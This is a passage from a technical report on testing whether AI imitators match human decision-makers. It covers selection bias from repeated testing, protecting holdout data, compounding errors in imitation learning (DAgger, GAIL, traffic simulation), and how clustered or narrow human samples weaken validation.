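The researchers first listed features of behaviour that earlier research suggested might matter, with 30 for public goods, 20 for bargaining and seven for money requests. An LLM then read each person's record from earlier games and scored each feature from 0 to 10, but only if the record contained direct evidence. For example, someone who contributed 20, 20 and 18, then only 4 after two others gave nothing, might score 8 for withdrawing when others behave badly. Nearly everyone in the money-request games had made just one choice, so those profiles describe types of response rather than people.

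Another LLM played the games with these profiles in its prompt. The researchers kept the games and the sampled profiles the same and varied only which features the LLM saw. They chose the features as follows:

1. Test each eligible feature alone. Among those that reduce the error in every learning comparison, choose the one with the lowest overall error.
2. Test each remaining candidate as an addition.
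3. Accept an addition only if it lowers the error in every learning comparison and overall. If several qualify, add the one with the lowest overall error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no addition qualifies.

For bargaining and money requests, the researchers split the learning data in half, built profiles from one half and compared the simulated results with people in the other, then swapped the halves. Requiring each new feature to lower the error in both comparisons prevented some doubtful additions. In bargaining, a preference for simple exchange ratios lowered the overall error by 0.025 but raised it by 0.062 in one comparison, so it failed this requirement. A tendency to look for trades that benefit both sides lowered the error in both, by 0.015 and 0.027, and was added instead. Public goods had only one comparison, on 48 games, so the requirement offered less protection there.

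The search stopped at two features in all three kinds of game:

| Game | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Withdrawing after others behave badly | Understanding the rules |
| Bargaining | Proposing trades of many chips at once | Looking for trades that benefit both sides |
| Money requests | Responding to the payoffs | Following the instructions |

This doesn't prove that a third feature would be useless. Some of the bargaining tests had as few as two usable groups of players in one comparison, so a small but real improvement could easily fail such a test.

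The researchers then tested the chosen profiles, unchanged, on people who had played under different rules. The validation data came from 250 public-goods games with 40 new designs, bargaining games with four types of chip instead of two or three, and money-request games with 884 new payoff designs. The score was

S = 100 × (D_reference − D) / (D_reference − D_human)

where D is the average Wasserstein distance between simulated and human results. D_reference is the distance for a simple uninformed guess, such as random requests, and D_human is the distance expected between two resampled sets of human results. A score of 0 is therefore no better than the uninformed guess, and 100 is about as close as another human sample would be. For public goods with one feature, the score is 100 × (0.2585 − 0.1486) / (0.2585 − 0.0907) = 65.5.

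| Game | No profile | One feature | Two features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 65.5 | 59.0 | 62.5 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 77.5 | 69.5 | 53.1 |
| Money requests | 12.2 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 70.8 |

One feature clearly beat no profile in all three games, with 95% intervals for the paired differences that exclude zero. Adding a second feature had reduced the error in every learning comparison, but it lowered the validation score in all three games. The intervals for these three differences all include zero, and if the second feature made no difference, all three scores would still be lower about one time in eight. The data therefore don't show that the second feature did harm, but they also show no sign of the improvement seen in the learning data. One likely reason is that the researchers had picked the best of six to ten candidates in each game, though the change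 of rules may also have contributed.

Bargaining was the only task in which showing the LLM every feature was clearly worse than showing it one. Even there, the result depended on how the researchers divided the data. When they put a mixture of two-, three- and four-chip games into both learning and validation, the search chose a different single feature, which scored 67.8, and the full profile scored 81.0. With different LLMs, the search also chose different features, and sometimes chose three or four instead of one or two. A builder who switches models should therefore repeat the selection.

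The money-request score has a more serious weakness. It pools requests from all designs with the same type of bonus, so an LLM can score well by making the right mix of requests in the wrong games. When Na and colleagues compared requests within each design, the LLM did better without a profile (an average distance of 0.27, against 0.32 with a one-feature profile). Leaving out the profile would therefore have been better for predicting how people would respond to a particular payoff rule.

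A search can also stop finding improvements long before the imitator matches people. In the public goods games, the search ended with a two-feature profile that scored 59.0 on the new games, where the human benchmark is 100. The builder therefore needs a criterion for deciding whether the imitator matches people, as well as a rule for ending the search.

### How repeated testing inflates a match

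Suppose the office tries 20 versions of its imitator, all of which have a true agreement rate with caseworkers of 70%. It scores each version on 100 decisions, and the errors in the scores are independent. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the office can expect the highest-scoring version to score between 78% and 79%. That would look like an improvement of more than eight points, even though all 20 versions are equally good.

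More decisions reduce the inflation, and more versions increase it. These are the expected best scores when the truth is 70%, using a normal approximation:

| Versions tried | 100 decisions | 600 decisions | 2,500 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 20 | 78.6% | 73.5% | 71.7% |
| 100 | 81.5% | 74.7% | 72.3% |

Versions of the same imitator tend to make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If their scores on the same decisions have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation falls from 8.6 points to 4.3. But the office's 600 validation decisions come from only six people, so they provide less information than 600 independent decisions would.

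Testing until something passes has the same effect. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the results are independent. Automated loops make it easy to try this many. CityReal's search, for example, can score up to 60 candidates in one run.

### Protecting the test data

The safest approach is to keep a final test set and use it only once. If the imitator fails and the office changes it in response, the decisions of the caseworkers in that set become validation data, and the next final test needs decisions from different caseworkers.

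Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, showed how to use the same held-out data many times with less risk. The builder submits each version to a program that controls the data:

1. The program scores the version on both the training data and the held-out data.
2. If the two scores are close, it returns only the training score. It adds random noise to the threshold for "close", so the builder can't work out exactly where the threshold lies.
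3. If the scores are far apart, it returns the held-out score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The builder can overfit the held-out data only by learning about it, and can learn very little about any one record from these answers. In a demonstration with random labels, where no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%, repeatedly using an ordinary held-out set produced a score of about 63% on that set. With the protected version, the reported score stayed close to 50%.

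This method needs a lot of data because the noise must be large enough to hide any one person's influence but small enough to leave the score useful. No amount of noise does both with six caseworkers.

A small office can limit its queries more simply. It might allow itself five attempts at the final test, learn only whether each version passed, and stop at the first pass. If it also reduces the chance of a false pass from 5% to 1% per attempt, the total chance across all five stays at or below 5%. This works even if the office changes the imitator after each failure, because knowing only that a version failed gives it almost no information for fitting the next version to the test. The test does need about 50% more caseworkers to keep the same chance of passing.

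### Experiments the model has already read

A test set can give misleading results if it was in the language model's training data, even if the builder has no access to it beforehand and uses it only once. Many famous psychology experiments are described online along with their results, so a model may reproduce those results without being able to predict how people would behave in a new experiment.

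One remedy is to test on data published after the model's training data ends. The main models in Na and colleagues' study had knowledge cutoffs of May and September 2024, and the three human datasets first appeared in August and September 2025. The models' training data could still have included descriptions of older versions of the same games. The researchers had also read the newer studies and cited two of them when defining features that the search later selected. The dates alone therefore can't rule out that the studies' results influenced those definitions, although the citations don't show that they did.

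Collecting new decisions from people on new cases is safer still. A builder who has to use a published experiment can change the amounts, names or rules and collect new human answers, so that recalling the original results helps the model less. A large drop in accuracy on the changed version would suggest that the model had memorised the original, provided that the new version is no harder to predict.

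The office's claims are private, so a public model probably wasn't trained on them. But the office should check whether anyone has fine-tuned the model on them or pasted the approval rates into its prompt.

### A stopping procedure

The office has 34 caseworkers for training and validation, and plans to recruit at least 100 new ones for the final test. It could proceed like this:

1. Write down the match criterion, the largest number of versions to try (say 20), and how many changes in a row may fail before the search ends (say three).
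2. Divide the 34 caseworkers into two halves. Train each version on one half and score it on the other, then swap.
3. Change one thing at a time and accept the change only if it improves the score in both halves. Record every attempt, including failures.
4. End the search when a version meets the criterion in both halves with some room to spare, when three changes in a row have failed, or after 20 versions. With only 17 people in each half, the office has to go by the estimates themselves, because an equivalence test would need more people.
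5. If a version met the criterion, train it on all 34 caseworkers, make no further changes, and test it once on the new caseworkers. Include new claims if the imitator will have to decide them.
6. Report the result together with the number of versions tried.

If no version meets the criterion in step 4, the office should leave the final test set alone and find out why:

- If the best version does well on its training caseworkers but badly on the others, it is overfitting. The office needs more caseworkers or a simpler model.
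- If it does badly on both, the office should try a different starting model or check its records for errors.
- If it is already close to the noise ceiling, more tuning won't help. The office can record information that the files lack, such as phone calls, or accept that nobody could meet this criterion with these data.

The office can then run one more search, again with a fixed number of versions and preferably with new validation caseworkers.

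If the final test is inconclusive, the office can add caseworkers, but it should have set the number in advance and used a stricter test to allow for the second look. If the imitator clearly fails, the office needs new people for any later test. It shouldn't widen the limit to fit the result. A wider limit needs a reason that would have been just as good before the test, such as a larger budget for referrals, and the office has to test it on new data.

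If time or money runs out before the imitator matches the caseworkers, the office should report that it found no match and let the caseworkers keep deciding the claims. The imitator might still be good enough for one simple type of claim, but the office would need to set a criterion for that type and test the imitator on decisions it did not use to choose that type.

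## Tasks with many steps

A benefit claim may need more than one decision. A caseworker might choose which documents to request, read what arrives, perhaps write again, and only then approve or refer the claim. An imitator could match caseworkers at 99% of these steps and still handle whole claims differently. If it requests a bank statement that no caseworker would have wanted, the file will soon record an extra letter, a three-week delay and an annoyed reply. No file in the reference data looks like that, so the imitator has learned little about what to do next, and its next choice may be worse.

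Testing on recorded files can't reveal this problem, because a person made all the earlier choices in them. The office needs *closed-loop simulation*, in which the imitator responds at each step to the consequences of its own earlier actions. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur this way in the horizon task, but they call it "open-loop". The simulation also needs a source for those consequences, such as a simulated claimant who answers letters, and an unrealistic claimant can make the comparison unreliable.

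### ALVINN and the careful driver

ALVINN, a driving network from the late 1980s, first learned from 1,200 artificial pictures of roads. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau warned that a network learning from a real driver would need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the next version, which did learn from a real driver. A person drove a van at roughly 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while the network learned to predict the steering from camera images. Because people stay near the middle of the road, the images never showed the van drifting towards the edge.

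Pomerleau solved this by using software to shift and rotate each image, producing 14 more. These showed the road as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or turned by up to 6 degrees. For each one, the software calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. After this training, the network could drive the van at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that were not in its training data.

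The 14 extra answers came from geometric calculations, not from the driver. That is reasonable for steering, but no formula can predict how a caseworker would respond to an unnecessary bank statement.

### How fast errors grow

Suppose a task has T steps, and the imitator makes an error with probability ε at each step in situations like those people recorded. If it recovers immediately, each error affects only one step, so the expected number of wrong steps is Tε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that is one wrong step.

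If it never recovers, every step after the first error is wrong as well. Step t is right only if the imitator has made no error up to and including that step, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵗ. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore

Σ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] = T − (1 − ε)[1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ] / ε

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T. With the same numbers, this gives 100 − 99 × (1 − 0.366), or about 37.

| Steps | Wrong steps if the imitator recovers at once | Wrong steps if it never recovers |
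|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 200 | 2 | 114 |

When Tε is small, the last column is roughly εT²/2, so a task that is twice as long has about four times as many wrong steps. On longer tasks, the number of wrong steps grows more slowly because it can't exceed the total number of steps.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave a general bound of this kind:

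J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of the task, π* is the person's policy and π is the imitator's. The bound assumes that each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and that ε is the imitator's average error rate in situations that the person reaches. The bound holds because the chance that the imitator makes any error during the task is at most Tε, and its first error can affect at most T steps.

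The growth is quadratic for some tasks, so no better bound holds for all tasks. But the bound can be uninformative about a particular task. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, it allows an extra cost of 100, which is the most that 100 steps can cost. The error rate in the bound is the rate on new runs, not on the training data.

### Asking people about the imitator's situations

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects human answers in the situations that the imitator gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*:

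1. Record people doing the task and train an imitator on their decisions.
2. Run the imitator and save every situation it reaches.
3. Ask a person what they would do in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and retrain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the version that does best on validation runs.

In early rounds, the person can take some of the actions in step 2, so a poor first version doesn't spend the whole run in situations a better one would never reach.

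Ross and colleagues tested this in a kart-racing game with a human driver. Training on more laps of the person's driving didn't make the kart fall off the track less often, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, which added one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds. In a Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck right up against an obstacle, where it had never seen the expert.

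Under certain assumptions, the extra cost now grows linearly with the number of steps:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

The O(1) term doesn't grow with T. ε_N is the average error of the single policy that best fits the situations from all N rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. If a caseworker can cancel the request for a bank statement, u is small. If one wrong letter ruins the claim, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again.

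The guarantee also requires about uT rounds, unlimited runs in each round, and a person who can answer in any situation. With limited data, the required number of rounds grows with the square of uT. The loss must also be strongly convex, which is true for some simple models but generally not for deep networks. If no available policy fits all the collected situations, ε_N stays high and the bound is weak.

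*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) tests separately how a robot's success depends on the number of answers it learns from and the situations they cover. A robot that learned from 26,373 answers in situations its teacher had reached succeeded 66.7% of the time. With the same number of answers in situations the robot itself had reached, it succeeded 87.8% of the time. Increasing the number of answers in the teacher's situations to 111,555 raised the success rate to only 78.8%.

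The main burden on the benefits office is caseworkers' time. If 50 simulated claims take ten steps each and a caseworker needs two minutes per step, one round takes about 17 hours. The question is also odd, because caseworkers must say how they would continue a file they would never have created. Some may answer as they would at work, while others may mostly try to undo the imitator's mistake.

*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that in live tasks, the system can start to oscillate when control keeps switching between the person and the policy, which makes it hard to give useful corrections. In a variant of DAgger called HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over and when to hand back control. Another variant, ThriftyDAgger, requests help only in situations that seem new or risky, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

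*The Blindfolded Controller* (Khan, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human expert with a pretrained decision model, because the model can easily answer in any situation. An office that did this would be training its imitator to match the decision model, so it would still have to show that the decision model decides as caseworkers do.

Before paying for any of this, the office should check that compounding errors are the problem. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) tried DAgger on two animal-tracking tasks that its cloned model never completed correctly. Accuracy stayed at 0%, and the model placed no markers in 60 test runs. The tasks were probably too hard for the model, although one round of DAgger with 50 runs per task is a small trial.

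### Does cloning have to compound errors?

Since 2024, several papers have shown that behavioural cloning can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. The bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask instead how good an imitator becomes after learning from n complete recordings with the negative log-likelihood. This loss adds up over all the steps of a recording, so a longer recording provides more evidence against a wrong policy. The expected shortfall in reward is then at most of the order of

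R log|Π| / n

where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies the imitator could learn. The number of steps doesn't appear. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows linearly. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the clone worse.

This result assumes that the person always does the same thing in the same situation, that one policy applies at every step, and that the person's policy is among those the imitator could learn. Human decisions often violate the first and last assumptions. A caseworker may approve the same claim only 70% of the time, and Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can remain when people vary like this, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. And if caseworkers rely on phone calls that the imitator never hears about, it can't learn their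 policy.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are harder still, because the imitator is nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that dampens disturbances on its own, if the imitator is a simple one whose actions change smoothly with the current situation. In systems that don't dampen disturbances, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out this exponential growth. However, plain cloning works if the recordings are spread over enough different situations.

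Two remedies avoid going back to people after every round. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that each can prevent exponential growth under suitable conditions:

- In *action chunking*, the imitator plans several actions and carries them all out before it looks at the situation again. This works if the system is stable without constant correction.
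- With *noise injection*, the builder adds small random disturbances while the expert acts, so the recordings include recoveries. This can work even if the system is unstable by itself.

Chunking may not be essential for reducing compounding error. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that a policy that reacts with a delay gets the same theoretical reduction. Varied data may be enough in practice. In the experiments of *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors had only a modest influence once the training data covered a moderate range of situations.

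The office could adapt noise injection by giving caseworkers half-finished claims that contain a deliberate mistake, such as an unnecessary request, and recording how they correct it. This takes one extra session rather than one for every version of the imitator, but the office has to guess which mistakes the imitator will make.

It should also simulate whole claims when choosing between saved versions. *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026) argues that errors which look small in the training loss can do disproportionate harm once the imitator acts on its own.

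### Training against a classifier

In *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, a classifier tries to tell human behaviour from simulated behaviour, and the imitator tries to fool it:

1. Run the imitator in a simulator and save its situations and actions.
2. Train the classifier to distinguish these from the human recordings.
3. Use reinforcement learning to reward the imitator for behaviour that the classifier takes for human.
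4. Repeat with the new imitator.

If D(s, a) is the probability the classifier gives that action a in situation s came from a person, the classifier minimises

−E_people[log D(s, a)] − E_imitator[log(1 − D(s, a))]

The best possible classifier gives D = p / (p + q), where p is how often people produce a given combination of situation and action, and q is how often the imitator does. If people produce it three times as often as the imitator, D is 0.75. If both produce every combination equally often, D is always 0.5 and the classifier can only guess.

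GAIL therefore compares both the situations the imitator reaches and the actions it takes. An unnecessary bank statement in a file reveals that the imitator handled it, even if its next action is sensible, so training discourages the imitator from creating such files. Nobody has to label anything, but the office needs a good simulator.

The method is hard to train. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) points to unstable training, overfitting by the classifier, and *mode collapse*, in which the imitator reproduces only some of the ways people behave. With training files from 28 caseworkers, a flexible classifier could memorise the real files and then reject any new file as fake, including one that another caseworker might have produced.

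### When the steps match but the outcome doesn't

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, November 2026) compared GAIL, cloning and several other methods both step by step and over whole episodes. It used two simulated road tasks with five possible actions at each step. In one, 52 people tried to cross a road on foot within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 people drove on a three-lane highway and tried to overtake every car.

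Their own method, SC-AIRL, builds on *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), which also trains a classifier but uses it to infer the reward behind people's actions. Standard AIRL assumes that people plan indefinitely far ahead. SC-AIRL instead trains four policies on the same reward, each of which adds up reward over a different number of steps. On the highway, these horizons ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. It then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation, since people may look further ahead on an empty road than when a car is approaching.

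The researchers tested the methods on eight of the 40 crossing maps and four of the 22 highway scenarios, all held out from training. The same people appeared in both the training and test data, so the results don't show whether the methods work for new people.

| Method | Crossing: negative log-likelihood | Crossing: gap in success rate | Highway: negative log-likelihood | Highway: gap in clearing rate |
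|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.95 | 19.0 points | 0.62 | 14.1 points |
| Time-to-collision rule | 1.17 | 51.4 points | 0.67 | 14.6 points |
| SC-AIRL | 1.58 | 17.8 points | 1.51 | 11.9 points |
| Standard AIRL | 15.67 | 28.0 points | 4.42 | 12.3 points |
| GAIL | 14.22 | 50.6 points | 5.76 | 14.6 points |

(The gaps are average absolute differences between each participant's rate and the imitator's. "Clearing" means overtaking every car. Lower is better in every column.)

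Cloning predicted individual actions best in both tasks, but SC-AIRL came closest to people's outcomes. On the highway, even standard AIRL came closer to people's outcomes than cloning did, although it was far worse at predicting individual actions. In the crossing task, SC-AIRL's small lead over cloning is weak evidence of a real difference, because the results of their three training runs overlap.

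Action totals are a poor test of whether a model decides as people do. In the crossing task, the time-to-collision rule, which acts on how soon a crash would happen, chose each action about as often as people did, with an average difference of 2.8 percentage points. But its success rate differed from theirs by 51 points, so it must often have taken those actions at the wrong times.

SC-AIRL's probabilities are also less useful than its outcomes suggest. It scored 1.58 in the crossing task, only slightly better than the 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5) it would have scored by giving all five actions equal probability. Its most likely action matched the person's choice 64.7% of the time, so it must have been far too confident when it was wrong.

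The highway outcomes need a baseline too. The time-to-collision rule and GAIL work very differently but have the same gap of 14.6 points, probably because people cleared the road in about 15% of episodes and these two methods hardly ever did. If so, cloning was barely closer to people than a driver who never clears the road.

For a task with many steps, the match criterion should therefore include at least one measure from each level. The office could require a low negative log-likelihood on recorded steps, and also require simulated claims to end in approval about as often as real ones and to take a similar number of letters.

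### Simulated road users

Developers of self-driving cars need simulated traffic that behaves like real traffic, and they have large amounts of recorded driving to compare it with. The main public test is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A model receives one second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, with up to 128 road users. According to *ECoSim* (2026), the score combines nine features of movement, interaction with others and position on the road. For each feature, it measures how probable the recorded behaviour is, given the distribution of the simulations.

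A higher score is better, but even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because the recording shows only one of the things those road users might have done.

Cloned traffic models suffer from compounding errors, and nobody can ask the recorded drivers what they would have done elsewhere. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues use the recordings instead, in a method called CAT-K:

1. Train the model by cloning.
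2. Simulate a recorded scene. At each step, take the model's K most probable moves and carry out the one that ends closest to the real road user's next position.
3. In each situation reached, treat the move that leads closest to the real next position as the correct answer.
4. Train the model on these answers.

Choosing among the likely moves keeps the simulation near the recording. If the real car turned left and the simulated one went straight, no sensible correction could be calculated from the recording. With K = 1 the simulation follows the model, and with K equal to the number of possible moves it follows the recording, which is ordinary cloning. As with ALVINN, the corrections are calculated, not given by a driver.

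After this training, a 7-million-parameter model beat a 102-million-parameter model from the same family and topped the Waymo leaderboard when the researchers submitted it. In a separate test on planning a single car's route, the method reduced collisions by 25.7% and driving off the road by 33.9%.

Newer papers report scores between about 0.71 and 0.78. On the official 2025 test, road users that keep a constant speed and direction score 0.3985, and the model in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) scores 0.7145. That model has no closed-loop fine-tuning, and it trails the leading models most on collisions and driving off the road, which is consistent with errors building up over the eight seconds. *RLFTSim* (2026), which fine-tunes with reinforcement learning, raised a briefly trained model's score from 0.7507 to 0.7642 and reached 0.7818 with a better model. Scores for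 similar models differ between papers, so small differences mean little unless they come from the same paper.

A high score doesn't guarantee safe driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt et al., 2026) compared a closed-loop-tuned model with drivers that learned mainly by practising against copies of themselves. These drivers gained reward for reaching their destination and lost it for crashing or leaving the road. Some also lost reward for departing from a small cloned model of human driving.

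The tuned model was the most realistic, scoring 0.755, compared with 0.725 for self-play with the human penalty and 0.68 for self-play without it. But when each drove among recorded traffic, self-play with the penalty caused collisions in the fewest scenes, 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for the tuned model and 2.1% for self-play without human data. The penalty was based on just 30 minutes of human driving, while the tuned model had learned from 52 days of it.

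*Apollo World* (2026) found a similar conflict. Closed-loop fine-tuning reduced the average position error of its simulated road users over four seconds from 0.79 to 0.74 metres. Reinforcement learning then lowered the collision rate from 1.51% to 0.60% but raised the position error to 0.78 metres.

The Waymo score also covers only a selected group of road users and favours those that the recording follows for long enough, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds separate checks for abnormal events among all moving road users. These checks matter because rare failures hardly affect an average. Even a collision rate of 0.7% means causing a crash about once in every 140 nine-second drives, which is far more often than any human driver does.

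## When the people sampled are too few or too alike

Every test so far compares the imitator with whoever happened to take part. If those people differ from the people it should represent, the imitator can pass and still be a poor match. A sample can go wrong in three ways, which look different in the results:

| Fault in the sample | Example | What the office would see |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people | Six caseworkers | Good scores on the people in the training data, worse scores on new people, and large differences between one new person and the next |
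| People too alike | 40 caseworkers with the same trainer and the same local rules | Equally good scores on new people from this office, but worse scores elsewhere |
| A few people supply most of the data | 40 caseworkers, five of whom made 80% of the decisions | Good scores on the busiest caseworkers, worse scores on the rest |

Sampling people who are too alike is the hardest fault to notice, because testing the imitator against others from the same office can't reveal it. Suppose a manager once told everyone there to refer claims from self-employed people. The imitator will learn this rule, and the caseworkers held back for the test will follow it too, so the imitator will score very well. Testing it against another 100 people from the same office would give the same result.

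Having too few people is easier to detect. The office can retrain the imitator several times, leaving out a different caseworker each time. If leaving out one person noticeably changes the imitator's decisions, the sample is too small.

### Counting people instead of decisions

The office has 4,000 decisions, but they come from 40 people, and decisions by the same person tend to be alike. The *design effect* is the factor by which this likeness increases the variance of an estimate. If each person makes m decisions, and two decisions by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the design effect is

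D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The office can calculate ρ from figures it already has. The caseworkers' approval rates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so their variance is 0.12² = 0.0144. If all decisions were independent, an approval rate based on 100 of them would have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100 = 0.0021. The ratio of the two is 6.86, so ρ is 5.86 / 99, or 0.059. Dividing 4,000 by 6.86 gives 583, so the 4,000 decisions estimate the approval rate about as precisely as 580 independent ones would.

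A correlation of 0.059 sounds negligible, but it applies to every pair of decisions by the same person. However many claims one caseworker decides, they are never worth more than 1/ρ, or about 17, independent decisions. If 400 caseworkers had decided ten claims each, the same total would be worth about 2,600. (Long records are more useful for learning how missing papers affect a decision, because each caseworker sees claims with and without them.)

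The office's equivalence test would have clearly passed if the 4,000 decisions had been treated as independent. That assumption shrinks the standard error from 1.90 to 0.72 points and puts the 90% interval for the 2-point difference between 0.8 and 3.2 points, inside the 5-point margin. With the decisions grouped by the 40 people who made them, the interval extended just past the margin.

Even 40 is too high a count if other offices want to use the imitator, because for them the sample is a single office. Suppose average approval rates differ between offices with a standard deviation of 6 points. The same data then support very different conclusions:

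| Whom the match is for | Standard error | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalent within ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 40 caseworkers only | 0.5 points | 1.2 to 2.8 | Yes |
| Anyone this office might employ | 1.9 points | −1.2 to 5.2 | Not shown |
| Caseworkers in all offices | 6.3 points | −8.4 to 12.4 | Not shown |

The first row assumes that the caseworkers would repeat 82% of their own decisions, so the only uncertainty left is their day-to-day inconsistency. The office couldn't calculate the last row from its own data, which can't show how much offices differ. All three rows apply to the same 100 claims. If the gap between the imitator and the caseworkers varies across claims with a standard deviation of 15 points, generalizing to new claims raises the standard error in the second row from 1.9 to 2.4.

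When some people contribute more decisions than others, Σnᵢ²/Σnᵢ replaces m in the formula, where nᵢ is the number of decisions by person i. Suppose the office had used its everyday records, in which five caseworkers decided 640 claims each and the other 35 shared the remaining 800. The 4,000 decisions would be equivalent to only about 130 independent ones, and the standard error would be 4.1 points.

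The office can avoid much of this loss by calculating each person's approval rate first and then averaging the 40 rates, which lowers the standard error to 2.2 points. It should also average the negative log-likelihood in the same way, or the score will mostly measure how well the imitator predicts five people.

Published significance tests often use the number of decisions as the sample size instead of the number of people. When Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the model it started from, their t-test had 1,985,732 degrees of freedom, because it treated each model's scores on the 992,867 held-out responses as independent. Those responses came from about 6,000 people. If the scores were as alike within a person as the caseworkers' decisions are, t would fall from 144 to about 44, so Centaur's lead isn't in doubt. But the same correction would reduce a t of 4 in a smaller study to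 about 1.2, which isn't statistically significant.

### What each way of splitting the data shows

The choice of test data determines which of these faults a test can detect:

| Held back for the test | A pass shows a match for | The imitator could still fail on |
|---|---|---|
| Random decisions | The same people on the same claims | New people and new claims |
| People | New people from this office on the same claims | New claims and other offices |
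| People and claims | New people from this office on new claims | Other offices |
| Offices | Other offices under the same rules | Countries with different rules |
| Countries | Countries similar to those in the data | New kinds of decision |
| Tasks | New kinds of decision by similar people | Different people |

A random split is the easiest to make and the least informative. If the office holds back 10% of its decisions at random, then for each of them the training data will still contain about 89 other decisions by the same caseworker and 35 by other people on the same claim. An imitator could do well by memorizing how strict each caseworker is and how often each claim was approved.

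Splitting by office requires several offices. With eight, the builder can train on seven and test on the eighth, repeating until each office has been the test office once. The builder should report all eight results, because the imitator can fail badly at one office and still have a good average.

Where people are sampled sometimes makes little difference. Zhang and colleagues used human data from research groups in different regions that had repeated well-known operations-management experiments. The results were consistent across sites and agreed with the original findings, some of which were about twenty years old. This is good evidence that the effects are general, though a benefits office with its own rules and managers may be less typical than a laboratory.

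Splitting by task can reveal differences that are much smaller in a split by person. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on three increasingly unfamiliar tasks (lower scores are better):

| New task | Centaur | Llama before training | Specialised formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar game with a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice between three options, where the closest training task had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
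| Logical reasoning, which the training data left out | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

With three options, the formula was only slightly better than giving each option equal probability, which would score 1.10. On new people doing familiar experiments, the formulas had scored much closer to Centaur.

### Models that learned the annotator

In their 2019 paper *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Mor Geva, Yoav Goldberg and Jonathan Berant examined three datasets of language questions written by paid online workers, a few of whom supplied most of the data. Models did better when they were given an identifier for the worker who wrote each question, and they could recognise the most productive workers from the text alone. Models often did worse on questions by workers who had contributed nothing to the training data. The researchers recommended using different workers for training and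 testing.

Those workers wrote whole sentences, which reveal more of a person's style than a choice between approving and referring does. The models were also much weaker than today's, but the recommendation still holds because a stronger model is at least as able to recognise a person's habits.

Later work found a problem that this split can't catch. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues examined 14 language benchmarks and found that workers tended to copy patterns from the examples in their instructions. All workers on a benchmark had read the same examples, so those whose work was in the test set tended to copy the same patterns as those whose work was in the training set. The office would have this problem if its instructions included three sample claims, all referred because of missing payslips.

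### Who takes part in research

Many published datasets are similarly narrow. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010) criticised psychology for drawing general conclusions from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and coined the acronym WEIRD for them. According to *Culture and Attention*, they argued that much of the field's data came from American undergraduates taking psychology courses.

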